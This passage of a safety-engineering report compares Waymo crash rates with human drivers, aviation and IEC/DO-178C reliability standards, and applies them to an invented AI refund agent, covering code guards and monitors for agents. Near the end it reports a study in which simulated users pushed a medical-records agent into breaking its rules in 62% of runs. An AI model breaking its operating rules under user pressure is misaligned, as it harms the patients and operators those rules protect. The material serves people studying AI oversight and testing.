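Finally, the risk balance depends on which human drivers the automated car is compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, attentive drivers have two, and an automated car has three. The car has a positive balance against the average but would probably fail the British test. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It cannot calculate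 a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

The age of the human-driven cars used for comparison seems to matter less. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

### What Waymo's crashes show

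The most detailed published comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

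The same journal has accepted a newer Waymo paper that covers 127 million miles and compares Waymo's vehicles with human drivers matched by location, day and hour. According to Awan, the paper found that Waymo's vehicles had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, including 189 fewer between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Waymo's announcement gives no uncertainty interval for that difference.

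Waymo has since extended its count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These figures use the published method but have not themselves been peer reviewed. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation on the counts, and they allow for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
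|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Any injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Only a large error in the benchmark would reverse these results. Without the correction for unreported injuries, for example, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

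In *Rise of the machines*, independent researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with the US government and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had such crashes 68% less often than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often but were hit from behind only 40% less often, which helps to explain the weakest result in the table.

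Results varied between cities. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the insurers' research institute where Teoh works, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for people, on a small sample. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90%. The two figures are compatible because Waymo counts only injury crashes, covers more years and gives extra weight to the busy streets where its taxis work. But the gap shows how much the size of a risk balance can depend on the analyst's choices.

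The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways during the institute's study period, and its cars often travel empty, so fewer occupants can be injured. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

These reductions may not hold for other companies, which do not publish the driverless mileage that outsiders would need to calculate their crash rates.

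### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The United States has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would result in 2.7 deaths on average, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 7% chance of having no deaths and a 25% chance of having at most one. Using a local death rate would change these numbers, but not by enough to show whether Waymo's cars are safer in this respect.

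The 95% reduction in serious injuries, a category that includes deaths, is encouraging, but a fleet could avoid most serious crashes and still have a rare fault that kills. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These were all crashes that human drivers had, so the simulations could not reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

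### The case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known argument for early release in a 2017 RAND Corporation study. They compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of simulated futures, early release nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Waymo cites the study in response to people who would wait for perfect technology.

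Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, and automated cars would take over half the miles. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 50 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 450. If the 90% safer cars are five years away, waiting for them instead of deploying the 10% safer cars now would lead to 250 more deaths.

The conclusion depends on how early release affects later progress. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve with experience on the road, so that releasing them early also makes better cars available sooner. But if early crashes caused a public backlash that delayed the better cars by one year, the delay would lead to 400 more deaths and outweigh the whole benefit of early release.

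The argument is weaker for an office agent, because it can often gain experience without exposing anyone to risk. A retailer can have its agent propose a decision on every refund while staff still make the decisions, and learn from the cases where the two disagree. The same method cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to an automated car.

### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a positive risk balance is not enough. One reason is that the total can improve while harm shifts to vulnerable people. Automated cars that saved 40 drunk drivers a year but killed 10 more pedestrians would have a positive balance, even though the pedestrians never chose to ride in them. Waymo's record so far is good evidence against such a shift towards pedestrians and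 cyclists, but it does not show whether injuries have shifted within those groups, for example towards children or wheelchair users.

Koopman also objects that a good average can hide negligent driving. A person who runs a red light cannot excuse it with ten years of careful driving. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses. Passing a stopped school bus seldom causes a crash, so it barely affects the crash rate, yet it puts children at risk and a human driver would be fined for it. A standard for behaviour deals with such violations better than an average crash rate does. The British draft principles described in the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* cover obeying traffic rules and anticipating hazards as well as overall safety.

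His third objection is that a regulator has to decide before launch, when the risk balance is only a forecast. Suppose a developer expects 20% fewer injuries, but its evidence is also compatible with 30% more. Releasing thousands of cars on that forecast would be an experiment on other road users. The German commission's wording, that a system must "promise" less harm, does not specify how certain the reduction has to be.

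Waymo accepts part of Koopman's criticism. It says its crash statistics are not meant to establish that its cars are "safe enough", and that it makes that judgement before each release through a safety case. The objections suggest that a developer should have to allow a margin for uncertainty and meet separate limits for particular groups and behaviours, but they do not make the comparison with human drivers useless.

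### Who gets the refund agent's errors

The refund agent can make fewer errors than staff overall and still leave one group of customers worse off. In this invented example, 100,000 of the million conversations a year are with customers who write in English as a second language. These customers are within the agent's operating domain because they write in English. Staff make an error in one conversation in 100 with any group of customers. The agent makes an error in one in 50 with second-language customers and one in 300 with everybody else.

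| Invented figures | Conversations | Wrong refunds by staff | Wrong refunds by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language customers | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Other customers | 900,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The agent halves total errors but doubles them for second-language customers. The retailer may cover the £40, but the customer has to notice the mistake and dispute it in a language they already find difficult. Judged only by total errors, the agent would keep its positive risk balance until second-language customers accounted for 40% of conversations.

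The retailer could send these customers to staff but, as with multi-item orders, the staff time would cost far more (£400,000) than it would save (£40,000). It would be cheaper for the agent to repeat the order number and the amount in plain English and ask for confirmation before it pays. This would have to prevent half of the group's errors to leave the group no worse off than before.

That seems a reasonable minimum for a service customers cannot easily avoid. A stricter rule requiring every group to gain equally would reject an agent that helped everyone but helped some people more than others.

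The retailer will not notice the problem unless it looks for it. A random audit of 1,000 conversations would include about 100 with second-language customers, and find about two errors in them. If the retailer audited 2,000 of this group's conversations, it could expect about 40 errors, compared with 20 if staff had handled the same number.

### Records that agents lack

Comparisons with human drivers depend on decades of government records, including state agencies' estimates of miles driven and police records of injuries. No public body counts how many refund conversations shops handle or how many end in a mistake. A retailer can count its AI agent's conversations from the logs, but it may never have kept comparable records for staff.

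A conversation is also a worse unit of comparison than a mile. Miles differ in difficulty, but researchers can adjust for the street and the time of day. Differences between conversations are harder to adjust for. One customer may ask where to post a parcel, and the next may dispute three refunds from two orders over 40 messages. If staff still take the hardest cases, the agent's error rate will be lower than it would be if the agent handled every case.

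Under-reporting can bias the comparison in the other direction. Suppose the retailer checks every payment the agent makes but learns of staff errors only when somebody complains, which happens in 40% of cases. It would record 4,000 errors by staff and 5,000 by the agent, even though staff had actually made 10,000. Disclosures are even harder to count, because a customer whose address went to a stranger may never find out. The fairest remedy is to have the same reviewers check random samples of staff and agent cases without knowing who handled each one.

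Researchers can compare the mix of failures even when nobody has recorded exposure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that automated cars and human drivers have, and it covers every US operator of automated cars, most of which publish no mileage. For the refund agent, second-language speakers' share of errors rises from 10% under staff to 40%. The retailer could use that rise to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the group is worse off, because the share would also be 40% if the group still had 1,000 errors and everybody else's had fallen from 9,000 to 1,500.

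## Failure-probability targets in aviation

The safety rule for large aircraft sets a maximum probability for each dangerous failure, with a lower maximum for failures that would have worse effects. Unlike comparing an agent with human staff, this approach doesn't require a record of how often the staff fail, which many companies lack.

In the United States, this rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised it through *System Safety Assessments* (2024). *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular, describes acceptable ways to comply. The manufacturer lists the aircraft's failure conditions, which are states that one or more failures or errors could cause, such as the loss of every cockpit display. It then classifies each condition by its effects, and the class determines the limit on the condition's probability.

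| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
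| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA's probability targets are orders of magnitude because data on component failures are imprecise. For a catastrophic condition, the limit is one in a billion per flight hour, but the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three in a billion. It also describes the limit in words, saying that the condition should not be expected to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring.

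### Where one in a billion comes from

The British aviation authority worked out the figure while certifying Concorde. In the 1960s it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. Systems could therefore cause one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved too laborious, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

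10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The result is far less exact than it looks, because the 100 was an assumption and the tenth was a rough estimate. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under the whole method, including its non-numerical rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record does not show that the number alone would have been enough.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

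The most important of the other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Suppose a valve fails once in 10 billion flight hours and the aircraft cannot survive without it. Its failure rate is a tenth of the numerical limit, but the FAA would normally reject the design. A long record without failures wouldn't help. The FAA wrote in *System Design and Analysis* (1988) that such experience "can never be enough". The FAA may, however, disregard a failure that any experienced engineer would agree simply won't happen, though the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for this. It may also accept a failure that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare weather or operating conditions, and it considers other well-justified cases individually.

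The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. For example, the loss of two pumps counts as a single failure if both stop when their shared power supply fails.

A backup gives no protection if it has already broken without anyone noticing. The 2024 circular gives an example in which two failures, with a combined probability of one in a billion, would destroy the aircraft. The design does not comply because one of the failures can stay hidden for 1,000 hours and has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 for such hidden failures.

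### Why software has no failure probability

Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will wear out. Software does not wear out. It fails systematically, meaning that an error in the code causes a failure whenever the software receives the inputs that trigger it. The FAA's 1988 circular excluded software from its probability methods because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing.

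The 2024 circular directs manufacturers of complex systems to development assurance, which means specifying, checking and testing software more rigorously the worse its failure could be. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as how fast testers find defects, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. The calculation for a catastrophic condition therefore includes failure probabilities for the sensors and pumps but not for the program that controls them. It also excludes probabilities for pilot errors, because the FAA considers it infeasible to quantify them.

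Software can still have a failure rate in a limited sense. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli point out that a program handles any given input either correctly or incorrectly, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. A language model adds more randomness because it may answer the same message differently each time. The refund agent's rate of one wrong refund in 200 conversations is a usable statistic, but it is difficult to estimate a rate for failures too rare to count.

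### A target for the refund agent

The same derivation works for the invented refund agent. Suppose the retailer will tolerate one bulk failure, such as the faulty update that corrupts 50,000 accounts, in 100 years. It identifies 20 failure conditions that could each cause one and gives them equal shares:

0.01 per year ÷ 20 = 0.0005 per year

0.0005 per year ÷ 1,000,000 conversations per year = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per conversation

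Each condition is therefore allowed to occur in at most 5 of every 10 billion conversations. The retailer expects the faulty update once in 50 years, which is 40 times the allowed rate.

The retailer could double the update's allowance by listing "faulty prompt" and "faulty model" as two conditions. An overall limit prevents this. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. It did so to simplify licensing, but a combined limit also removes the incentive to relabel hazards.

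### Six billion conversations

To find out how much testing the target requires, suppose a failure has probability *p* in each conversation. The chance of completing *n* independent conversations without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If an agent fails in each conversation with probability *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* conversations falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* conversations without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, they need 6 billion failure-free conversations. The agent would take 6,000 years to handle that many, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 9.5 billion conversations.

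Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle in aircraft software. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise concluded that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that demonstrating the reliability is usually harder than achieving it.

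A clean record from use also gives limited reassurance. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, an agent that has completed a number of conversations without a bulk failure has about an even chance of completing the same number again without one. After two years without a bulk failure, the retailer would have about an even chance of two more, while its target is measured in centuries.

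Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs that became more reliable as programmers removed their bugs. Each remaining bug caused failures more rarely than the one before, so it took longer to find. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Similarly, a company that patches its agent as failures appear may remove the common faults quickly, but it will learn little about those that appear once in a billion conversations.

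Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. The exception fits the refund agent better than an aircraft. If a simulated conversation takes 30 seconds and costs 2p, the retailer could run 10,000 copies of the agent at once and complete 6 billion conversations in about seven months, for £120 million. That is far more than it is worth spending to avoid a faulty update with an expected loss of £20,000 a year.

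The result would also be weaker evidence than it seems. The simulated customers would have to produce rare situations as often as real customers do. Six billion variations on last year's conversations could easily miss a fault that appears only when two suppliers merge. Any change to the model would restart the count from zero.

The retailer should count faulty updates per update rather than per conversation. Similarly, the FAA doesn't let a manufacturer average a failure that matters only during landing over the whole flight, because this would understate the risk. If the retailer updates the agent weekly, the limit is about 1 in 100,000 updates, and the rule of three requires about 312,000 updates without a fault. That again takes 6,000 years, so counting per update is more accurate but doesn't shorten the test.

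### Two failures that testers can measure

The rule against single failures offers a more practical approach. Suppose the retailer applies each update to 1,000 accounts first, as in the GAME example, and a separate check compares those accounts with a backup before the update goes any further. A bulk failure then requires both a faulty update and a check that misses the fault. If an update is faulty once in 50 years and the check misses one fault in 100, a bulk failure will occur once in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 times a year, which is within the limit of 0.0005.

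The retailer can test the check directly by planting 300 faulty updates in a copy of its system. If the check catches all of them, the rule of three gives an estimated upper limit of 1% on its miss rate, at least for faults like those the engineers thought to plant.

The calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the same language model writes the update and checks the accounts, one misunderstanding could make both steps fail, and the FAA would count this as a single failure. Butler and Finelli warn that even separately written programs may share errors, and that experiments can't prove their independence at very low failure rates. Simple code that compares account balances is a better check here than a second model.

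The check could also stop working unnoticed, for example after somebody renames a database field. Suppose this happens once in three years on average. Under the FAA's limit for hidden failures, the retailer would have to test the check often enough to keep the chance that it is broken below 1 in 1,000. If the retailer tested it every month, that chance could reach 1 in 36. Testing it every day with a planted fault would reduce the maximum to about 1 in 1,100.

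### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable AI models could adopt numerical limits too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls these limits risk thresholds and defines them by the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a developer might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

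The paper reports that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, so there is no obvious figure to copy from other industries.

Estimating the risk is harder still. Testers can find out fairly quickly whether a model can break into a practice network. To estimate the risk from that result, the developer must also know how many criminals would use the model, how skilled they are and how well their victims are protected. Past incidents provide little data, and the remaining information is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which have intelligence on attackers. Developers therefore mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards.

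*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. A capability threshold set this way may be too strict if few criminals can get access to the model. Two thresholds in the same policy may also allow very different levels of risk without anyone having chosen the difference.

The paper suggests using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. In an invented example, a developer tolerates one extra successful attack on a hospital every ten years, and criminals make 200 attempts a year, of which 1 in 1,000 succeeds. A model would reach the limit if it raised the success rate to 1.5 in 1,000. The developer would then find the test score at which a model gives criminals that much help and use that score as the capability threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts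 from a similar baseline.

The resulting threshold is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 50 to 800 a year, the tolerable increase in the success rate varies by a factor of 16. The paper therefore recommends that developers base their decisions mainly on capabilities and treat a risk threshold as one consideration among several. Exceeding the threshold could require the developer to inform its board or a regulator, or to test the model further, without automatically stopping the release.

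The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) takes a similar approach. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act initially identifies these models by the amount of computing used to train them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers this measure suitable only as a first filter.

Under the Code, developers should define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. For the main risks, these criteria are tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers may use risk estimates in addition to the tiers but not instead of them.

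Developers must also apply a safety margin, because a model may become more capable after the tests, testers may fail to draw out its full abilities, and users may bypass its safeguards. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and better prompting has raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points after release. The developer should act once a new model scores 45%. The Code sets neither a maximum probability of harm nor a size for the margin, so two developers could follow it and accept quite different risks.

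The FAA similarly expects a manufacturer without good data to build extra caution into the design or the analysis. The manufacturer may later use experience in service to relax some precautions, for example by checking a part less often. AI developers could relax their margins in the same way if they recorded how much each model's abilities grew after release.

### Numbers as guides to decisions

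The main objection to numerical targets is false precision. A claim of 5 in 10 billion sounds like a measurement even when its inputs are guesses. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming accidents to be sufficiently improbable are often wrong, and not because of dishonesty. Targets also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests having different assessors estimate each step towards the harm, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. For the refund agent, one person could estimate how often updates are faulty and another how often the check misses a fault.

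Rough numbers can be good enough to choose between designs. By the retailer's estimates, the staged update makes bulk failures 100 times rarer than updating every account at once. Even if the check misses ten times as many faults as expected, bulk failures are still ten times rarer. The same estimates are much weaker support for the claim that a bulk failure will occur only once in 5,000 years.

Targets are also more defensible for frequent failures. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. A limit of one disclosure per 100,000 conversations is modest enough, because 300,000 test conversations are enough to check it. The retailer can reasonably make this limit a condition of release. For bulk failures, it should put more weight on whether any single failure can cause one and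 whether the check still works.

The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. Suppose a faulty update gets past the check in its second year and corrupts 50,000 accounts. The retailer had calculated about a 1 in 2,500 chance of this within two years. It might have been unlucky, but it is much more likely that an estimate was wrong or that the faulty update and the check's failure to catch it had a common cause. The retailer should stop further updates until it knows which.

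## Safety integrity levels and design assurance levels

The FAA leaves software out of its failure probabilities and relies on development assurance instead. Many other industries do much the same. The standards sort systems into levels by how much depends on them and require stricter development at higher levels. Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SILs), and aircraft makers use design assurance levels (DALs).

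### Random and systematic failure

Random failures come from wear or chance, while systematic failures recur whenever their trigger recurs. For example, if a refund program reads the American date 03/04 as 3 April, every copy of the program will get every such date wrong from its first day.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If each of two hard disks has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken at a given moment, and they fail independently, the chance that both are broken is 1 in 10,000. A second copy of the refund program gives no such protection, because it would misread the same dates.

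A language model's failures are systematic, but its varying answers can make them look random. Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent three times on every message and takes the majority decision. The error rate falls to 2.8% for a message that the agent misreads 10% of the time, but rises to over 99% for one that it misreads 95% of the time.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK nuclear regulator ONR, also classes AI failures as systematic in principle. But nobody can predict which inputs will trigger them, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random. The usual methods for random failures still don't work, because they trace a system's failure back to a failed part, and engineers can't identify such a part in a trained model.

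### The two SIL tables

Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It covers safety functions, such as a sensor and valve that shut down a boiler before it bursts. The developer works out how reliable the function must be and reads the level from one of two tables, combined here. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

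| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous use: average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means that the function has to act no more than once a year. A boiler's shutdown valve may sit idle for years and break without anyone noticing, so the relevant figure is the chance that it is broken when the pressure rises. Suppose it breaks once in 100 years on average and engineers test it every year. Each breakdown then lasts about half a year before somebody finds it:

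0.01 breakdowns a year × 0.5 years = 0.005

This is within SIL 2. A machine's speed control, by contrast, has to work all the time. An accident may follow almost as soon as it fails, so the relevant measure is how often it fails.

The lower ends of the SIL 4 ranges are also the best figures anyone may claim for a single system. The IEC chose them as the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time, and accepts that simple systems might do better.

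IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, but it allows a developer who has met all the requirements for a level to claim the corresponding failure figure. The requirements on systematic faults are based on industry experience and judgement. Calling software "SIL 3" therefore means that its developers used methods IEC considers sufficient for that level, not that anyone has measured its failure rate. At higher levels, the standard favours stricter methods, such as mathematical proof. IEC also sets minimum levels of independence for assessors.

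### SIL 3 or no SIL at all

Suppose the refund agent tries to open the wrong customer's record 1,000 times a year. Existing checks stop 960 of these attempts, which leaves the 40 wrong openings from the medical device example. The retailer wants a better guard that allows at most one disclosure in ten years and, to be cautious, counts every wrong opening as a disclosure. The two tables then give very different levels:

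0.1 disclosures a year ÷ 1,000 attempts a year = 10⁻⁴ per demand, which is SIL 3

0.1 disclosures a year ÷ 8,760 hours a year ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which just misses SIL 1

The hourly table applies because the guard has to act nearly three times a day. The standard does not cover a system that can make the risk tolerable on its own and needs less than SIL 1, so it would place no requirements on this guard. A retailer that used the wrong table could pay for unnecessary SIL 3 development.

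Both tables suit a device that works until it breaks and then stays broken until it is repaired. A guard built on a language model may classify one request correctly, misclassify the next and be right again a minute later, although nothing has broken. Its hourly failure rate also depends on its workload, so if the number of wrong attempts doubles, the rate doubles even though the model is the same.

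Failures per demand are a better measure for such a guard, but they change with the mix of requests. Suppose the guard misjudges one in ten wrong attempts involving two customers with the same name and address, and makes no other mistakes. If such cases are 1 in 1,000 of all wrong attempts, the guard fails once in 10,000 demands and meets the target. If a family discount raises their share to 1 in 100, the same guard fails once in 1,000 demands and drops from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2.

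### Design assurance levels

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for developing aircraft software. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition, shown to change the result on its own |
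| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision, with every outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires more independence, meaning that someone other than the author must verify the work. This requirement applies to roughly 30 objectives at Level A and only a few at Level D.

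Traceability also increases with the assurance level. At Level D, developers link the software's main requirements to those of the aircraft system. From Level C upwards, they also link detailed requirements to the source code, so a reviewer can find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

The last column is known as structural coverage. Suppose a guard should release a refund if the customer number matches and the one-time code is correct, or if a supervisor has approved it. A programmer writes "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions. Level B requires the whole rule to come out true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Two tests can do this, one with the right number and code and one with both wrong, and neither reveals the mistake. Level A requires at least four tests, including one in which only the number is right. The testers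 find the error when the faulty guard releases the refund in that test.

Unlike IEC 61508, DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its levels.

### Why a language model cannot supply the evidence

A developer who tried to certify a language model at the upper levels would first need complete requirements. Adelard points out that if engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably write conventional software to produce it. In practice, the training data serves as the specification. For a language model, that data includes a huge amount of text that was not written to specify how to handle refunds.

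Traceability fails for a language model because nobody can link the requirement "do not reveal another customer's address" to particular parameters among the model's billions. Testers can easily achieve structural coverage but learn very little from it, because the model does much the same arithmetic for every message. One test can run nearly all of its code and still show only how the model answers one customer.

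Testers of ordinary software also rely on boundary values. If they can see how the code compares amounts, and it handles refunds of £199, £200 and £201 correctly, they can infer that it will handle £150 too. Adelard warns that AI can fail far from any boundary testers would expect. Repairs are also less predictable, because retraining a model to fix one error can change its answers to unrelated messages.

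Computer-based safety systems at UK nuclear sites need evidence of excellent development practice and an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard finds both hard to provide for AI, because development methods change too quickly for good practice to settle and independent assessors can do little more than test the model from outside. It concludes that nobody can currently show that AI components are as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be.

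A model might be more reliable than some SIL 1 software. Little evidence shows that each step up in SIL reduces systematic failures tenfold, which is a reasonable objection to judging software by its development process. But a model's developer who accepts this objection would have only test results, which cannot support claims about very rare failures.

### Giving the level to a guard

The usual solution is to assign the level to a simple guard and none to the model. The refund agent's guard could check that the requested record belongs to the logged-in customer. This takes a few lines of code, which engineers can specify completely, trace to a requirement and test to Level A coverage. They could also plant 30,000 wrong requests and run the tests in minutes. If the guard stopped them all, they could claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 10,000.

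Adelard describes three types of monitor for AI systems. The first checks that inputs are within the operational design domain. The second tracks the model's internal state, often through a confidence score, which Adelard says nobody should treat as a probability. The third keeps outputs within limits known to be safe, but also blocks some useful actions. The guard on customer records is of this third type. It can identify the forbidden records but not the one the agent needs.

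Guards work especially well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Adelard gives the example of an AI that proposes designs, which conventional software then evaluates. Most of the proposals can be bad as long as the evaluation reliably finds a good one. Similarly, the refund agent could plan a sequence of tool calls, and ordinary code could run the plan on a copy of the database and check the balances before any real account changes.

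A good guard does not by itself justify using the agent. Adelard notes that if every output that gets past the guard is safe, a random number generator in place of the AI would be safe too. The retailer still has to show that the agent handles refunds better than the alternatives.

Aviation does not normally let a developer rely on the guard alone for safety. Under ARP4754A, SAE International's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, a developer can lower the assurance level of one of two independent parts, but generally by no more than two steps. A model behind a Level A guard would therefore still need to meet Level C, which has 62 objectives and requires traceable source code. An office agent that cannot kill anyone probably doesn't need this rule, but the rule limits how far a company can cite aviation practice to justify using an unrated model.

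A member of staff can also serve as the guard, but Adelard warns that this works only if the person can recognise when to intervene and do so in time. Someone who has approved 500 correct refunds that day may not look closely at the next one.

### What code can and cannot enforce

Hong and colleagues use the term "symbolic guardrails" for guards that apply explicit rules in ordinary code. They found that such guards could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%) across three benchmarks, though the share varied considerably from one benchmark to another. The agents in the table run on GPT-5, and the medical agent's users are not deliberately attacking it.

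| Benchmark | Rules that code can enforce | Runs that broke such a rule without guards | Tasks completed without guards | Tasks completed with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The improvement in task completion was statistically significant for the car and medical agents but not for the airline agent. When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break its rules, it broke them in 62% of runs.

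Limiting the agent's tools also helped. The medical agent broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs when it had general-purpose tools that let it write its own database requests. Giving it eight specific tools instead reduced this to 23%, before the researchers added any guards.

Hong and colleagues report no violations with the guards in place, but they did not measure this, because the guards reject every call that breaks a coded rule. The result depends on the rules being right and the code being correct. A language model generated the medical rules, and the researchers left out ten that needed a medical expert, such as a rule on the appropriate dosage units for each drug.

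Guards written in code cannot reliably judge an agent's tone or whether it has invented a fact. They also cannot easily enforce the order of topics in a conversation, such as asking for a passenger's details before the trip details. Rules that require common sense are also hard to enforce. For example, one rule tells the airline agent to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but people can ask in many ways. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want something for my wasted day".

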